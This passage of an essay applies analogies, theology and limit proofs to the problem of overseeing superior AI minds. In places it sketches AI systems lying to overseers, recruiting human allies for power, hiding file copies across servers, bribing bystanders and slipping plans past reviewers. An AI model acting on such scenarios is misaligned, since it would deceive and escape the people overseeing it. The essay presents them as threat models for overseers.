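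Browne's *Things Divine and Supernatural Conceived by Analogy with Things Natural and Human* (1733) tried to defend analogy without a shared core. He held that analogy, unlike metaphor, requires a real likeness between the natures of two things. In his view, people have no direct idea of God's knowledge, so they use their idea of human knowledge to stand for something that truly corresponds to it. But without a way to inspect the correspondence, nobody can tell which parts of the human idea to keep. Overseers of an AI system are better off here than theologians because they can run tests.

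### Humans and chimpanzees

The most familiar analogy for a superior AI is that it is to humans as humans are to chimpanzees. This analogy contains many separate conclusions, though people usually offer it as a single thought. Each conclusion depends on some cause that may or may not be present in the AI's case.

| Between humans and chimpanzees | Why it is so | Between the system and humans |
|---|---|---|
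| Chimpanzees cannot foresee the means humans will use, such as a tranquilliser dart | They do not know that such means exist | Carries over, where the system knows of means that people do not |
| Humans harm chimpanzees without hating them | They want the forest for timber and farmland | Carries over as a possibility |
| Humans compete for territory, mates and status | Evolution gave them these drives | Fails: the system did not evolve |
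| Chimpanzees cannot question humans or bargain with them | They share no language | Fails: people can talk to the system |
| Chimpanzees had no say in what humans are like | They did not design humans | Fails: people build and train the system |
| The survival of chimpanzees depends on human decisions | Humans control the land and the weapons | Undecided: it depends on what the system comes to control |
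| Some humans protect chimpanzees | They feel sympathy, or find them interesting | Undecided: it depends on the system's goals |
| No chimpanzee can learn calculus | Its brain is not up to it | Undecided: people may or may not have similar limits |

A single example, such as the case of the forest, is enough to show that a more capable creature can do great harm without malice. But we cannot infer from it how likely such harm is when the more capable party is a machine with different goals.

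The three failures make the analogy less frightening, but each comes with a complication. A system that learned from human writing may have picked up something like ambition or fear by imitation, so overseers should look for these, though the comparison with chimpanzees gives them no reason to. A shared language lets overseers ask a system what it is doing, but it also lets the system lie to them or talk them into agreements, which humans cannot do to chimpanzees. As for design, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has pointed out that developers do not write down an AI system's behaviour as programmers did for Google Maps. They train the system and then see how it behaves. Still, they choose the training, run the tests and can switch the system off, which is more influence than any chimpanzee has had over a human.

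For most of the time that people have had roughly modern brains, they had little power over chimpanzees as a species. They began to threaten chimpanzees' survival only after many generations had accumulated tools, farming and guns. Greater intelligence was presumably necessary for this power, but for a very long time it was not sufficient. A superior AI might accumulate the equivalent in far less time, or people might prevent it from doing so, and the analogy does not show which is more likely.

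Scotus's test also exposes a problem in a common argument, which holds that humans control chimpanzees because humans are smarter, that the system will be smarter than humans, and that it will therefore control humans. The middle term is "smarter", which in the first premise covers language, teaching, toolmaking, skilled hands and cooperation among thousands of strangers, but in the second might mean only that the system is better at mathematics and programming. Models that can help prove famous conjectures but can barely load a dishwasher are smarter than people only in the second sense. The argument may still work for a system that has all the relevant abilities, but someone should list those abilities and check whether the system has them.

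### A child, an empire and a market

Cotra has also compared people to an eight-year-old who inherits a large company and has to hire an adult to run it. Unlike the chimpanzees, the child must choose among candidates who know more than she does and can work out what she hopes to hear. A dishonest candidate may well give the best interview. The comparison is less useful for deciding what to do, because a child's situation differs from that of AI developers. Real children have courts and relatives to protect them, and they grow up. But a child can't copy a candidate a thousand times and watch how the copies behave in a thousand different companies, which is roughly what AI developers can do.

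When people compare superior AI to an advanced society meeting a less advanced one, they often have the Spanish conquest of Mexico in mind. Both sides were human, so the example shows that a decisive advantage does not require a better kind of brain. But smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, and most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were Indigenous allies of the Spanish. An overseer who thinks only about Spanish weapons will miss both factors. The alliances are probably the part most applicable to AI, since a system seeking power could also look for people with their own reasons to help it.

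A market is a more peaceful example of something that outperforms any individual at a task. No one person knows exactly why copper costs what it does, because the price reflects the knowledge of thousands of buyers and sellers. Yet people can predict that the price will rise if a large mine closes, and they set rules for markets they don't fully understand. Markets show that people can live with a process whose workings they can't follow, but they are less useful for thinking about deception, since a market has no plan to hide. Companies come closer to having such a plan. Cotra notes that they are made up of people and yet often pursue things that are not simply an average of what those people want.

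These comparisons differ because people devised them to answer different questions. The child comparison helps people think about how to judge a superior mind's motives, and the market comparison helps them think about how to predict its results. Someone who uses the market comparison to judge motives, or the conquest comparison to answer every question, is likely to make mistakes.

### Expecting a person and expecting a machine

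Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are among the best-known advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, but they don't accept every argument for it. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they reject the claim that AIs will resent working without pay and turn on humanity in revenge. They argue that vengefulness in people comes from particular arrangements in human brains, and that intelligence alone is no reason to assume a machine has anything similar.

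One explanation for anthropomorphism is that people normally predict each other by imagining what they would feel in the other person's position. This works when the other mind is similar to their own. Covers of old pulp magazines showed insect-like aliens carrying off beautiful women, presumably because the illustrators imagined being the alien and found that they were still attracted to women, though a real insect-like alien probably wouldn't be.

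The opposite error, which Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanomorphism, is to expect an AI to behave like a stereotypical machine. For example, people might expect it to carry out an instruction without realising that its owners meant something else. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system good at predicting the world would know what its owners meant, but they worry that it would not care.

The main historical example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who in 1989 called it ridiculous to think that a machine would ever beat him. He believed that intelligence included intuition and imagination, which machines lacked. In 1996 IBM's computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn for a long-term advantage, which he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and the next year it beat him in a match. Deep Blue searched so many continuations that the long-term value of the sacrifice showed up in its calculations,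 even though it had no intuition about pawns.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the two errors sides of one fallacy, and "if a mind works, it is humanlike" is logically equivalent to "if a mind is not humanlike, it does not work". Kasparov was right that good sacrifices in human chess come from intuition, which is a vertical relation in Hesse's terms, but he assumed that they could have no other source. A mind's lack of a human trait rules out an effect of that trait only if nothing else could produce the effect, and that is much harder to establish than the lack itself.

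Human comparisons can still be right. A language model may well answer an insult angrily, because angry replies often follow insults in the text it learned from. That prediction sounds anthropomorphic, but it is based on how the model was made, and anyone can test it. Avoiding both errors also doesn't establish Yudkowsky and Soares's own conclusion that a superintelligence would be indifferent to people. They recognise this and argue for that conclusion separately, based on how developers train AI systems.

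### Whether anyone can do without analogies

Some people want far fewer of these comparisons. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) collected ten, including a superior alien species, the sorcerer's apprentice and an engineered virus. He complained that they convey almost nothing about real AI systems while giving the impression that someone has a specific, credible model of those systems.

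Barnett mainly objects that people choose analogies selectively. In one of Cotra's examples, the AI is a baby chimpanzee that a family raises with love and that may tear off someone's face when it grows up. Barnett asks why she didn't pick a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee shows a well-raised creature could turn out dangerous, but he sees no reason to think it shows this is likely. He makes a similar point about the claim that evolution selected humans for reproducing but produced people who care about other things. Someone could equally compare training an AI to what one person learns in a lifetime, and might then reach a more optimistic conclusion.

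Barnett accepts analogies that explain or illustrate an idea. He also accepts them as members of a reference class, provided that people look for all the relevant cases and not only the ones they like. Less capable animals have fared very differently alongside humans. Chimpanzees are endangered, while dogs are thriving, and so are rats, despite efforts to exterminate them. Cattle are numerous, but most are killed for food. Humans are far more capable than all four, so the gap in capability cannot by itself explain the differences. What humans want from each animal, and how easily they can control it, seem to matter more. However, humans are the more capable species in every case, so in this important respect the sample size is one.

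David Manheim replied in the comments that Barnett had not offered a real alternative. Barnett expected people to deliberately shape AIs to fill human roles and AIs to come to share many human concepts, and he had described this as a straightforward extrapolation of current trends. Manheim said that without an explicit model behind it, this was "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and that an open analogy at least lets people see the argument. Barnett had labelled the passage as a picture and not an argument, which weakens the criticism somewhat.

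Manheim is right that forecasting the behaviour of a system nobody has seen requires assuming that it will resemble something. But some resemblances are much better supported than others. This year's AI models and next year's have similar hardware, similar training and often the same developers, so people know a good deal about why they behave alike. People can also check the forecast within a year, sooner than anyone can check the comparison with chimpanzees. However, overseers most need forecasts about systems they can't supervise, and extrapolation is least reliable there because the patterns seen in today's systems might not hold.

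Another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested that anyone who uses an analogy should pair it with a plausible rival and explain where between the two they think AI lies. This small change would deal with most of Barnett's complaint about selection. A writer who had to discuss the golden retriever alongside the chimpanzee would need to say what makes some animals safe to raise, which is what an overseer wants to know.

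### Unlimited minds in people's heads

People also reason by analogy from human minds without intending to. The best evidence comes from Justin Barrett and Frank Keil's experiments on how people think about God, described in *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (1996). Barrett and Keil suspected that people asked directly about God would give theologically correct answers, so they also tested people's memory for stories.

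In the main version, 22 university students heard eight stories of about 100 words in which God did something. In one, a boy has caught his leg between two rocks in a river and prays. God is answering another prayer elsewhere in the world when the boy begins, but before long pushes one of the rocks so that the boy can free himself. After each story the students heard statements and had about two seconds to mark whether each one had been in the story. Forty-four statements were about basic facts, such as whether the boy was swimming alone. Another 22, for which the correct answer was always no, gave God a human limit that the story had not mentioned, for example, that God had just finished answering another prayer when he helped the boy.

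According to Peter Westh (2011), in *Anthropomorphism in God concepts*, the students got 86.2% of the basic facts right but only 38.8% of the statements about God. Guessing would have given 50%. Yet in a questionnaire nearly everyone agreed that God has no such limits. (Some were atheists or agnostics, whom Barrett and Keil had asked to answer as if God existed.)

A general habit of answering yes could explain some of the errors, but not most of them. The right answer was also no for 23 of the 44 basic facts. Even if every mistake on the basic facts had been a wrong yes, the students would have got about 74% of those 23 right, nearly twice their score on the questions about God.

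A more serious worry is that the stories suggested a human God. "Before long" hints at a delay, and most people who hear that someone was busy and then helped will assume that the help came afterward. Barrett and Keil replied that when they made people more aware of their own theological beliefs, those people gave God fewer human limits, although the stories had not changed. The human-like readings also appeared when people had the text in front of them, so poor memory cannot be the whole explanation. However, individual accuracy on the statements about God ranged from 27% to 91%.

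Westh raises a different objection. Several of the limits, such as being in one place or moving from one place to another, apply to any physical object, not only to people. Some of the errors may therefore show that participants imagined God as a thing in space, not specifically as a human being. He also reports that Barrett found much the same pattern in a later study of Hindus, so the effect is not limited to American students.

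A later study, *Attributes of God* (2016), asked people directly which human properties God could have, and they chose psychological properties more often than bodily ones. In *Core Intuitions About Persons Coexist and Interfere With Acquired Christian Beliefs About God* (2017), Michael Barlev, Spencer Mermelstein and Tamsin German asked Christians to judge single statements as true or false instead of using stories. People were slower and less accurate when Christian teaching conflicted with what is true of ordinary persons, as it does for "all beliefs God has are true". This makes it less likely that the wording of Barrett and Keil's stories explains the whole effect.

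In *Children's Understanding of Ordinary and Extraordinary Minds* (2010), the psychologists Jonathan Lane, Henry Wellman and Margaret Evans asked 56 preschoolers what various characters, including ordinary people and God, would know or believe. At a certain age, children who understood that people can be ignorant or mistaken thought that God could be too. Older children made an exception for him. The children seem to have started from an ordinary mind and then learned to remove its limits. In a 2014 study, they asked children and adults what an all-knowing being would know. The youngest children often denied that it would know very much, so hearing the words "knows everything" was evidently not enough to give them the concept. Children came to appreciate the breadth and depth of such knowledge only gradually.

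These results probably transfer to AI in one respect. An overseer can know that a system runs as thousands of copies and still assume, during an incident, that it does one thing at a time. The students in Barrett and Keil's study made this mistake about God when answering quickly, as someone handling an incident would have to. AI systems that chat in fluent, friendly prose may encourage the mistake even more than the stories did.

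The comparison is weak in other respects. People in these studies could not check how many prayers God answers at once, whereas engineers work with AI systems every day and can look at the logs. With practice, engineers may stop making human assumptions, at least about the systems they know. It is also sometimes correct to expect human limits. Barrett and Keil could treat every human limit people attributed to God as an error because they compared people's answers with the stories and with people's own stated beliefs. But an AI system can lose track of a long conversation, and an overseer who has learned to think of it as unlimited would fail to expect this.

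The effect of reminding people what they believe suggests an easy precaution, which is to show anyone who has to make quick decisions about an AI system a short list of the ways it differs from a person. The evidence comes from students listening to stories, so the precaution is worth testing on people who supervise AI systems.

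## Describing a superior mind by what it is not and cannot do

A list of ways a system differs from a person is a small negative description. Someone who reads "it does not handle one request at a time" can avoid a mistake without knowing how the system thinks. Some medieval theologians held that people can describe God only by saying what God is not, and Maimonides made the strictest case for this view.

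### Maimonides on God's knowledge

The Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides set out the argument in his *Guide for the Perplexed* (1190; English translation 1904), starting from God's unity. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Maimonides* explains, he held that God has no parts, not even distinct qualities. If God had both wisdom and power, something would have had to join them, and God would then depend on an earlier cause, which Maimonides thought absurd. For a similar reason, he thought God cannot belong to a wider class of things, as humans belong to the class of animals.

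Maimonides argued that "more than" makes sense only when two things have the same attribute in exactly the same sense. People can compare a mustard seed with the sphere of the fixed stars, despite the enormous difference in size, because both have length, breadth and depth. But nobody says that a certain heat is similar to a certain colour. In his view, God shares no attribute with his creatures, so God's knowledge is not a larger amount of human knowledge, and the two have only the word "wisdom" in common. Aquinas later rejected this position when he denied that "wise" is equivocal.

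For Maimonides, "God is powerful" means that God does not lack power, and does not have it in any way comparable to how other things have it. The second clause is meant to stop people from cancelling the two negatives in "does not lack." If someone says that a dog does not lack sight, listeners rightly conclude that the dog can see. Maimonides had in mind sentences more like "This wall does not see." That is true, but the wall isn't blind either, because a wall could never have or lose sight.

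He also allowed descriptions of what God does. Fire softens wax, hardens clay and blackens sugar, and nobody concludes that fire is soft, hard and black. In the same way, people can call God merciful if they mean only that some of his actions resemble those of a merciful person.

Maimonides thought that negations could bring people closer to the truth. He imagined someone who knows only that something called a "ship" exists. A second person learns that it is not a mere property of something else. The next two rule out minerals and plants, and later people rule out various shapes and structures. The tenth, who has learned that it is not solid, has almost as good an idea of a ship as someone who knows that it is long, hollow and made of wood. Maimonides added that each denial has to come from a proof, "not by mere words".

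Most of his premises are false of any finite mind. An AI system has parts, some of which engineers can remove. It has causes, and it belongs to the wider class of computer programs. Its memory is measured in the same units as any other machine's, so it can literally have more memory than another system. His argument therefore does not rule out enlargement for such a mind, but anyone who says a system has "more" of something should be able to name a quality that both things being compared have. This is easy for arithmetic and much harder for wisdom. His point about fire doesn't depend on God's unity, so it applies to AI systems too, and a system that comforts grieving people need not be kind.

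Maimonides also used negation to describe something finite, the heavens. Astronomers of his time had measured the heavens and followed their motions, but he thought nobody could know what they were made of, because their matter was unlike anything on earth. He thought people could say only what the heavens were not, for instance that they were neither light nor heavy. Newton later showed that the heavens do have weight, since the force that pulls an apple to the ground also holds the moon in its orbit, and nineteenth-century chemists identified familiar elements from the light of the stars. Maimonides' caution about positive descriptions did not protect him from error, because his denial rested on a false theory.

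### More than a denial

In the *Summa*'s discussion of the word "wise", Aquinas objected that Maimonides had misdescribed what believers mean. When they speak of the living God, they mean more than that he causes life or differs from lifeless things. Aquinas also argued that if "God is good" meant only that God causes good things, people could just as well say that God is a body, since he causes bodies too.

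In *On Negative Theology*, Hilary Putnam (1997) found the disagreement between Maimonides and Aquinas less clear-cut than it is usually thought to be. Taken at face value, Aquinas's example of healthy medicine suggests that God is good because he is the source of goodness in creatures, which is what Maimonides said about descriptions of God's actions. Putnam thought Maimonides feared that people would worship something they had made up, while Aquinas feared that they would be left with a God about whom they believed nothing.

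Aquinas's objection is strong when an overseer has to judge motives. "It has not deceived us" is true of an honest adviser, but also of a paperweight and of a liar who has not yet had a reason to lie. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a system's advice wants to know that something about the system makes it tell the truth, and denials can establish this only if they rule out every other explanation. People also tend to take the denial of one quality as an assertion of its opposite. Scott and Citron (2016), in *What Is Apophaticism?*, note that "not evil" is not equivalent to "good", since a thing may be neither. Someone who hears that a system has no hostility towards people may conclude that it is friendly, when it may have no attitude to people at all.

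Modern defenders of negative description do not all defend the same thing. Scott and Citron wanted to rehabilitate apophaticism, the view that God is beyond description and conception. They considered the argument that negative sentences are prudent because someone who says less has fewer chances to be wrong. They decided that this cannot help someone who believes God is indescribable, because "God is not a body" still describes him a little. But they thought it was a suitable reason for someone who believes God is very hard to describe, or only partly describable, to use negative sentences. An overseer is in roughly that position with a superior mind, so the argument supports negative descriptions of machines better than it supports apophaticism.

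In *Languages of ineffability*, Sebastian Gäb suggests that theologians who pile up denials about God are mainly trying to break the habit of talking about him as if he were one more object with properties. On this account, a denial can be useful even when it conveys almost nothing new. An engineer who already knows that a system has no face or childhood might still benefit from a reminder before a long conversation with it.

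### How much a negation is worth

Gäb also reports the philosopher Walter Stace's objection that no clear line separates negative words from positive ones. "Heavy" looks positive and "not light" negative, yet they mean much the same. The objection matters little if we judge a statement by how many possibilities it rules out, whether or not it contains the word "not". Maimonides himself compared negations to being told that something in a house is neither a plant nor a mineral. The listener learns that it is an animal, but not which animal.

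Information theorists use bits to measure how much someone learns from a statement. Learning that a statement with probability *p* is true gives log₂(1/*p*) bits. Ruling out half the possibilities gives one bit, and ruling out three quarters gives two. Suppose a system has hidden a copy of a file on one of 64 servers, each equally likely.

| What the overseer learns | Servers left | Bits gained |
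|---|---|---|
| It is not on server 17 | 63 | 0.02 |
| It is not in the London building, which houses 32 of them | 32 | 1 |
| It is not on any of the 60 servers that engineers have searched | 4 | 4 |
| It is not on any server except number 5 | 1 | 6 |

The last row gives exactly as much information as "it is on server 5". An overseer who rules out servers one at a time also ends up with six bits, but the first denial gives about a fiftieth of a bit, while the sixty-third gives a whole bit because it leaves only one server. This is why Maimonides's tenth person does so well. The earlier denials had left few candidates, at least for someone who already knew what sorts of objects there are.

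The table assumes that the list of servers is complete. Suppose instead that there was a one-in-ten chance at the start that the copy was somewhere else, perhaps on a laptop nobody had thought of. Each server the engineers clear makes this more likely, and after they have cleared 63, the chance has risen to 88%. If it was only one in a hundred at the start, it is now 39%. So even though all 63 denials are true, an overseer who goes straight to server 5 may well find nothing.

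Bits also measure how far a statement narrows the possibilities, but not how much that matters. An overseer who was already nearly certain that a system had no route to the internet would gain almost no information when an engineer confirmed it. But if the engineer had found a route, the overseer would have had to rethink every other precaution.

### Vinge's wall

The most sweeping negative claim about superior minds is that people cannot foresee what will happen once such minds exist. Vinge wrote in 1993 that their arrival would be a point where "our models must be discarded". He reported that science-fiction writers, whose trade was careful extrapolation, had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They used to place the unknowable millions of years ahead, in the age of galactic empires, but now even an interplanetary civilisation seemed impossible to predict.

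Vinge reasoned that extrapolation depends on the causes of a trend staying the same. Animals adapt mostly at the speed of natural selection, where each trial is a living creature. People can run trials in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Someone who had studied only natural selection would have had no basis for predicting cities. Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence to bring a change as large as the one from natural selection to human thought.

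Five years later, in *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, Vinge made the milder claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He also ranked several scenarios by likelihood, while calling it foolish to bet on them. The economist Robin Hanson, who had organised the debate, complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhuman minds did. The complaint is fair, but the milder claim is easier to believe, because anyone who can rank scenarios can foresee at least a little of what would follow superhuman intelligence.

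Another participant, Hal Finney, argued that even insects can predict people to some extent. A butterfly that flies away from large moving animals is in effect following a rule about humans, and the rule is useful because some humans try to catch butterflies with nets. Cockroaches and lice have thrived alongside people without understanding human society. Finney concluded that people might similarly form simple, correct beliefs about minds far beyond their own.

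Finney's butterflies show that prediction doesn't always require understanding. But their rule works for nets because a person with a net resembles the predators that butterflies have always had to escape. It is useless against insecticide, or against a farmer who ploughs up the meadow for reasons unrelated to butterflies. An overseer's simple rules may likewise fail in unfamiliar situations, and the overseer couldn't learn this from their success in familiar ones.

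### Options nobody has thought of

Yudkowsky uses the term cognitive uncontainability for cases where an overseer cannot survey all of an agent's options in some domain. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, treats superior intelligence as the classic cause, since anyone who could predict a better player's every move could play equally well. It isn't the only cause, because a program that is less capable than a person overall can still surprise people if it searches among options they find hard to think about. Most stories about AI programs finding odd solutions fit this description.

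In the weak form, the overseer fails to think of an option but would see its point if shown it. In the strong form, the overseer would not expect the option to work even after seeing it. Arbital's example is a person about a thousand years ago who wants to cool a house. Running river water past the walls would make sense to this person. A design for an air conditioner would not, and even someone who happened to imagine it would have had no reason to build it, because it relies on facts that nobody then knew, such as how the temperature of a gas changes with its pressure.

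The difference matters for any overseer who plans to approve a system's actions in advance. Review works reasonably well against weak uncontainability, because a reviewer who reads "bribe the night guard" will understand it. Against the strong form it may work in reverse. A reviewer who sees an odd metal box with a fan in it, and can't see what the box could possibly do, is likely to let it through as harmless. A cautious reviewer could refuse everything that lacks an explanation, at the cost of refusing most of what makes a superior mind useful. (Whether every such plan has an explanation that people could follow is a further question, about cognitive closure.)

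Some domains are small enough for people to survey completely. People can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so even a superintelligence could do no better than draw against someone who knows the strategy. Arbital adds that the machine would have options outside the rules if it could make its circuits act as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the opponent. The computer and the opponent are part of the wider world, which people can't survey completely.

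People who doubt that overseers can set reliable bounds usually appeal to the richness of such domains, with human psychology as the standard example. Nobody has a complete account of what can persuade or confuse a person, and past discoveries have often been surprising. The doubters also note that people a thousand years ago had much the same brains as people today but could not have listed the options now available, and that every generation has been tempted to think it finally had the full list.

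Those who think overseers can set some bounds on what a superior mind could do point to domains that people know well. Chemists understand chemical reactions precisely and know why the rules hold, so they can be confident that no mind will turn lead into gold by mixing reagents. A weaker argument concerns travel faster than light. If it were possible, some older civilisation might well have used it to reach the earth, so the absence of visitors is slight evidence that even the most capable minds will never find a way. The evidence is only slight because there may be no older civilisations.

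The historical argument is weaker than it seems, because many old limits have survived. Euclid proved over two thousand years ago that there is no largest prime number, and his proof still holds. But people have to word a limit carefully, as the example of gold shows. Physicists have used particle accelerators to turn minute amounts of lead into gold. It is still true that nobody can make gold from lead by chemistry, but the broader claim that nobody can make it from lead by any method, which is the one a medieval treasurer would have cared about, is false.

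### Two limits on any mind

Suppose that a computer chooses a 128-bit key, a string of 128 zeros and ones, by the equivalent of fair coin tosses, and that nothing the guesser can observe depends on the result. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. A mind gets one guess and may choose it by any method it likes. Whatever the method, it gives each key *k* some probability *q*(*k*) of being the guess. The chance of success is then

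Σ *q*(*k*) × 2⁻¹²⁸ = 2⁻¹²⁸

because the probabilities *q*(*k*) add up to 1. The method has dropped out of the answer, so a superintelligence does exactly as well as a child. Repeated guesses help only in proportion to their number. A machine that had tried a trillion different keys every second since the Big Bang would have had about one chance in 800 million of finding the right one.

The proof holds only if the key is random and the guess is blind. Between 2006 and 2008, a programming mistake in the Debian operating system limited its encryption software to about 32,768 possible keys for each key type and kind of machine. A mind that noticed this could find the key within seconds. It might also read the key from the computer's memory or talk an employee into revealing it. If the mind has seen messages encrypted with the key, its guess is no longer blind, because those messages depend on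 the key.

An overseer should therefore be wary of quoting the tiny number alone. If the chance that one of the assumptions is false is *ε*, the best guarantee available for a single guess is

chance of a breach ≤ 2⁻¹²⁸ + *ε*

When *ε* is one in a hundred, the first term is negligible. Doubling the length of the key would shrink that term further but make the overseer practically no safer. The overseer's time would be better spent finding out who can read the computer's memory.

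Another limit comes from chaos, the tendency of small differences in some systems to grow very fast. Suppose that the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If the first measurements have an error of size *e*, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches *E*, it lasts for

*T* = 2 log₂(*E* / *e*) days

Measuring 1,000 times more finely adds 2 log₂ 1,000 days to the forecast, or about 20, and measuring a million times more finely adds about 40. To gain a whole year, the forecaster would need measurements about 10⁵⁵ times as fine. The doubling time is a property of the atmosphere, so greater intelligence would not change it. The formula assumes a perfect model, so a superior mind could still do much better than today's forecasters if their models are poor. It could also predict averages, such as next July being warmer than next January, but it could not say whether it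 will rain on a particular afternoon two years from now.

This assumes that the mind only watches. Someone who wants a dry wedding next year can hire a hall instead of relying on a forecast, and a mind that can act can often make its predictions come true in the same way. It also need not predict far ahead if it can keep correcting course, as a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees for months without forecasting. Chaos may even help, because a small push at the right moment can have a large effect in a system where small differences grow quickly. A mind that measures and pushes often could steer such a system with very little force. The limit on forecasting is therefore a poor guide to the limit on control, though people can easily mistake one for the other.

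### Proved limits and conjectured ones

Both of these limits are proven from their assumptions, but many of the limits that people rely on in computing are unproven. Researchers believe in them because able people have tried for decades to get past them and failed. Those failures may reflect the limits of the people as well as the difficulty of the problem, so a superior mind might succeed where they did not.

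Two such beliefs were disproved in October 2026. The 3SUM problem is to decide, given three sets of whole numbers, whether some number in the first plus some number in the second equals one in the third (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues, 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*). Standard methods take about *n*² steps when each set has *n* numbers, and the 3SUM hypothesis held that no algorithm could reduce the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard method takes about *n*³ steps for *n* points, and *All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Few Weights per Node* (Abboud, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes the matching hypothesis that the exponent cannot fall below 3.

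Computer scientists had based many results on these hypotheses. Vassilevska Williams and Williams, in *Subcubic Equivalences Between Path, Matrix, and Triangle Problems*, had shown that shortest paths belongs to a group of problems that either all have algorithms with an exponent below 3 or all lack them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used the 3SUM hypothesis to argue that a time-consuming step in their method was "likely necessary".

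One of Kirkpatrick's co-authors, Virginia Vassilevska Williams, then helped to refute both hypotheses. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered the exponent for 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 and for shortest paths from 3 to 2.9995. In a note on the write-up, Vassilevska Williams wrote that an internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which she and Josh Alman simplified and strengthened.

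The new methods have almost no practical effect and won't make navigation apps faster. The new exponent reduces the number of steps by about 1.6% for sets of a billion numbers and by about 0.7% for a network of a million points. These figures ignore the methods' fixed overhead, which could easily outweigh the reduction. Halving the work on 3SUM would require *n* to be about 10³⁷⁶, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

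Such hypotheses now deserve less weight. The argument that Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave for their computationally intensive step no longer works, and the other problems in the shortest-paths group now have algorithms with exponents below 3, though perhaps only just below. These hypotheses were very nearly right, so an overseer who had assumed a machine needed *n*² steps would have been only slightly wrong. But other false conjectures could be wrong by much more, and a mathematician who cannot prove a limit usually can't say how far off it might be.

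Cryptography depends on limits of this kind. Most encryption on the internet is secure only if certain mathematical problems are too hard for an attacker to solve in a reasonable time. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, each company had independently discovered that some of the cryptography used on the internet is weaker than people had believed. The flaws are in the mathematics, so they existed long before anyone noticed them. The companies told the US government before publishing the statement. They did not name the algorithms, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reports that they will not publish their methods.

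*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that a week of conflicting warnings had rattled markets before the announcement. The companies said that the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, newer methods that the US standards institute NIST approved because they should withstand quantum computers. They said those methods rest on different mathematics. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is close. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. Outsiders don't know which algorithms the models weakened, or by how much, so they cannot tell whether this case is closer to the 1.9992 of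 3SUM or to something that would matter a great deal.

The proof about blind guesses still holds, and a random 128-bit key is as hard to guess as it ever was. The models found weaknesses in mathematics that people had trusted to leave an attacker with no better method than guessing. In the inequality above, *ε* had always been larger than people supposed, even in the years when nobody could have demonstrated it.

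Anthropic and OpenAI defended their tests by arguing that in cryptography "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them". That is sound practice, but how much trust a system earns depends on who has tried to break it. The post-quantum standards have withstood human experts and presumably some very capable models, and cryptographers have good reasons to prefer them. However, they also rest on problems that people believe are hard but have not proved to be. Testing the standards against each new model will keep the evidence current, but it cannot show whether they would withstand a mind that nobody has built yet.

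The one-time pad is a well-known cipher that is secure however intelligent the attacker is. The sender combines the message with a random key of the same length and never uses the key again. An eavesdropper who has the encrypted text but not the key learns nothing about the message except its length, because for every possible message of that length, exactly one key would have produced the same text. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s. Hardly anyone uses the one-time pad for ordinary traffic, because the two parties must first securely share a key as long as all the messages they will ever send.

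## Describing a superior mind by its goals and results

Shannon's proof assumes nothing about how the eavesdropper thinks, only what she can see and what she wants to find out. A structural description of a superior mind likewise relates its goals to its results without specifying its thinking. An overseer can sometimes work with such a description, but a novelist has to supply the character's thoughts. When Vinge tried to write fiction about an artificially amplified human mind, the editor John Campbell replied, "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else", in a letter quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*.

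### A score across all environments

The most ambitious structural description is a formula for intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, started from the informal idea that intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their framework, the agent and the environment take turns: the agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a number called the reward. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as possible, but each environment has its own rules for giving rewards, so this goal can represent winning at chess, solving a puzzle or finding food. The agent can be anything that chooses actions, including a person pressing buttons.

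Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

Here *π* is the agent, or more exactly the rule that gives its next action from everything that has happened so far, and Υ(*π*) is its score. Each *μ* is an environment. The sum covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1, including environments that involve chance. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. That length depends on the computer that runs the program, so Legg and Hutter fix one in advance and call it the reference machine. The term 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit of complexity.

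Some weighting is unavoidable, because nobody can take an equal average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they think an intelligent agent should prefer simple explanations. In their example, a questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Every "yes" earns the note, except that the thirteenth gets the player shot. A sensible player says yes thirteen times and dies, while a dim one might survive by luck. Their formula still favours the sensible player, because games in which "yes" keeps working are simpler and count for more. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

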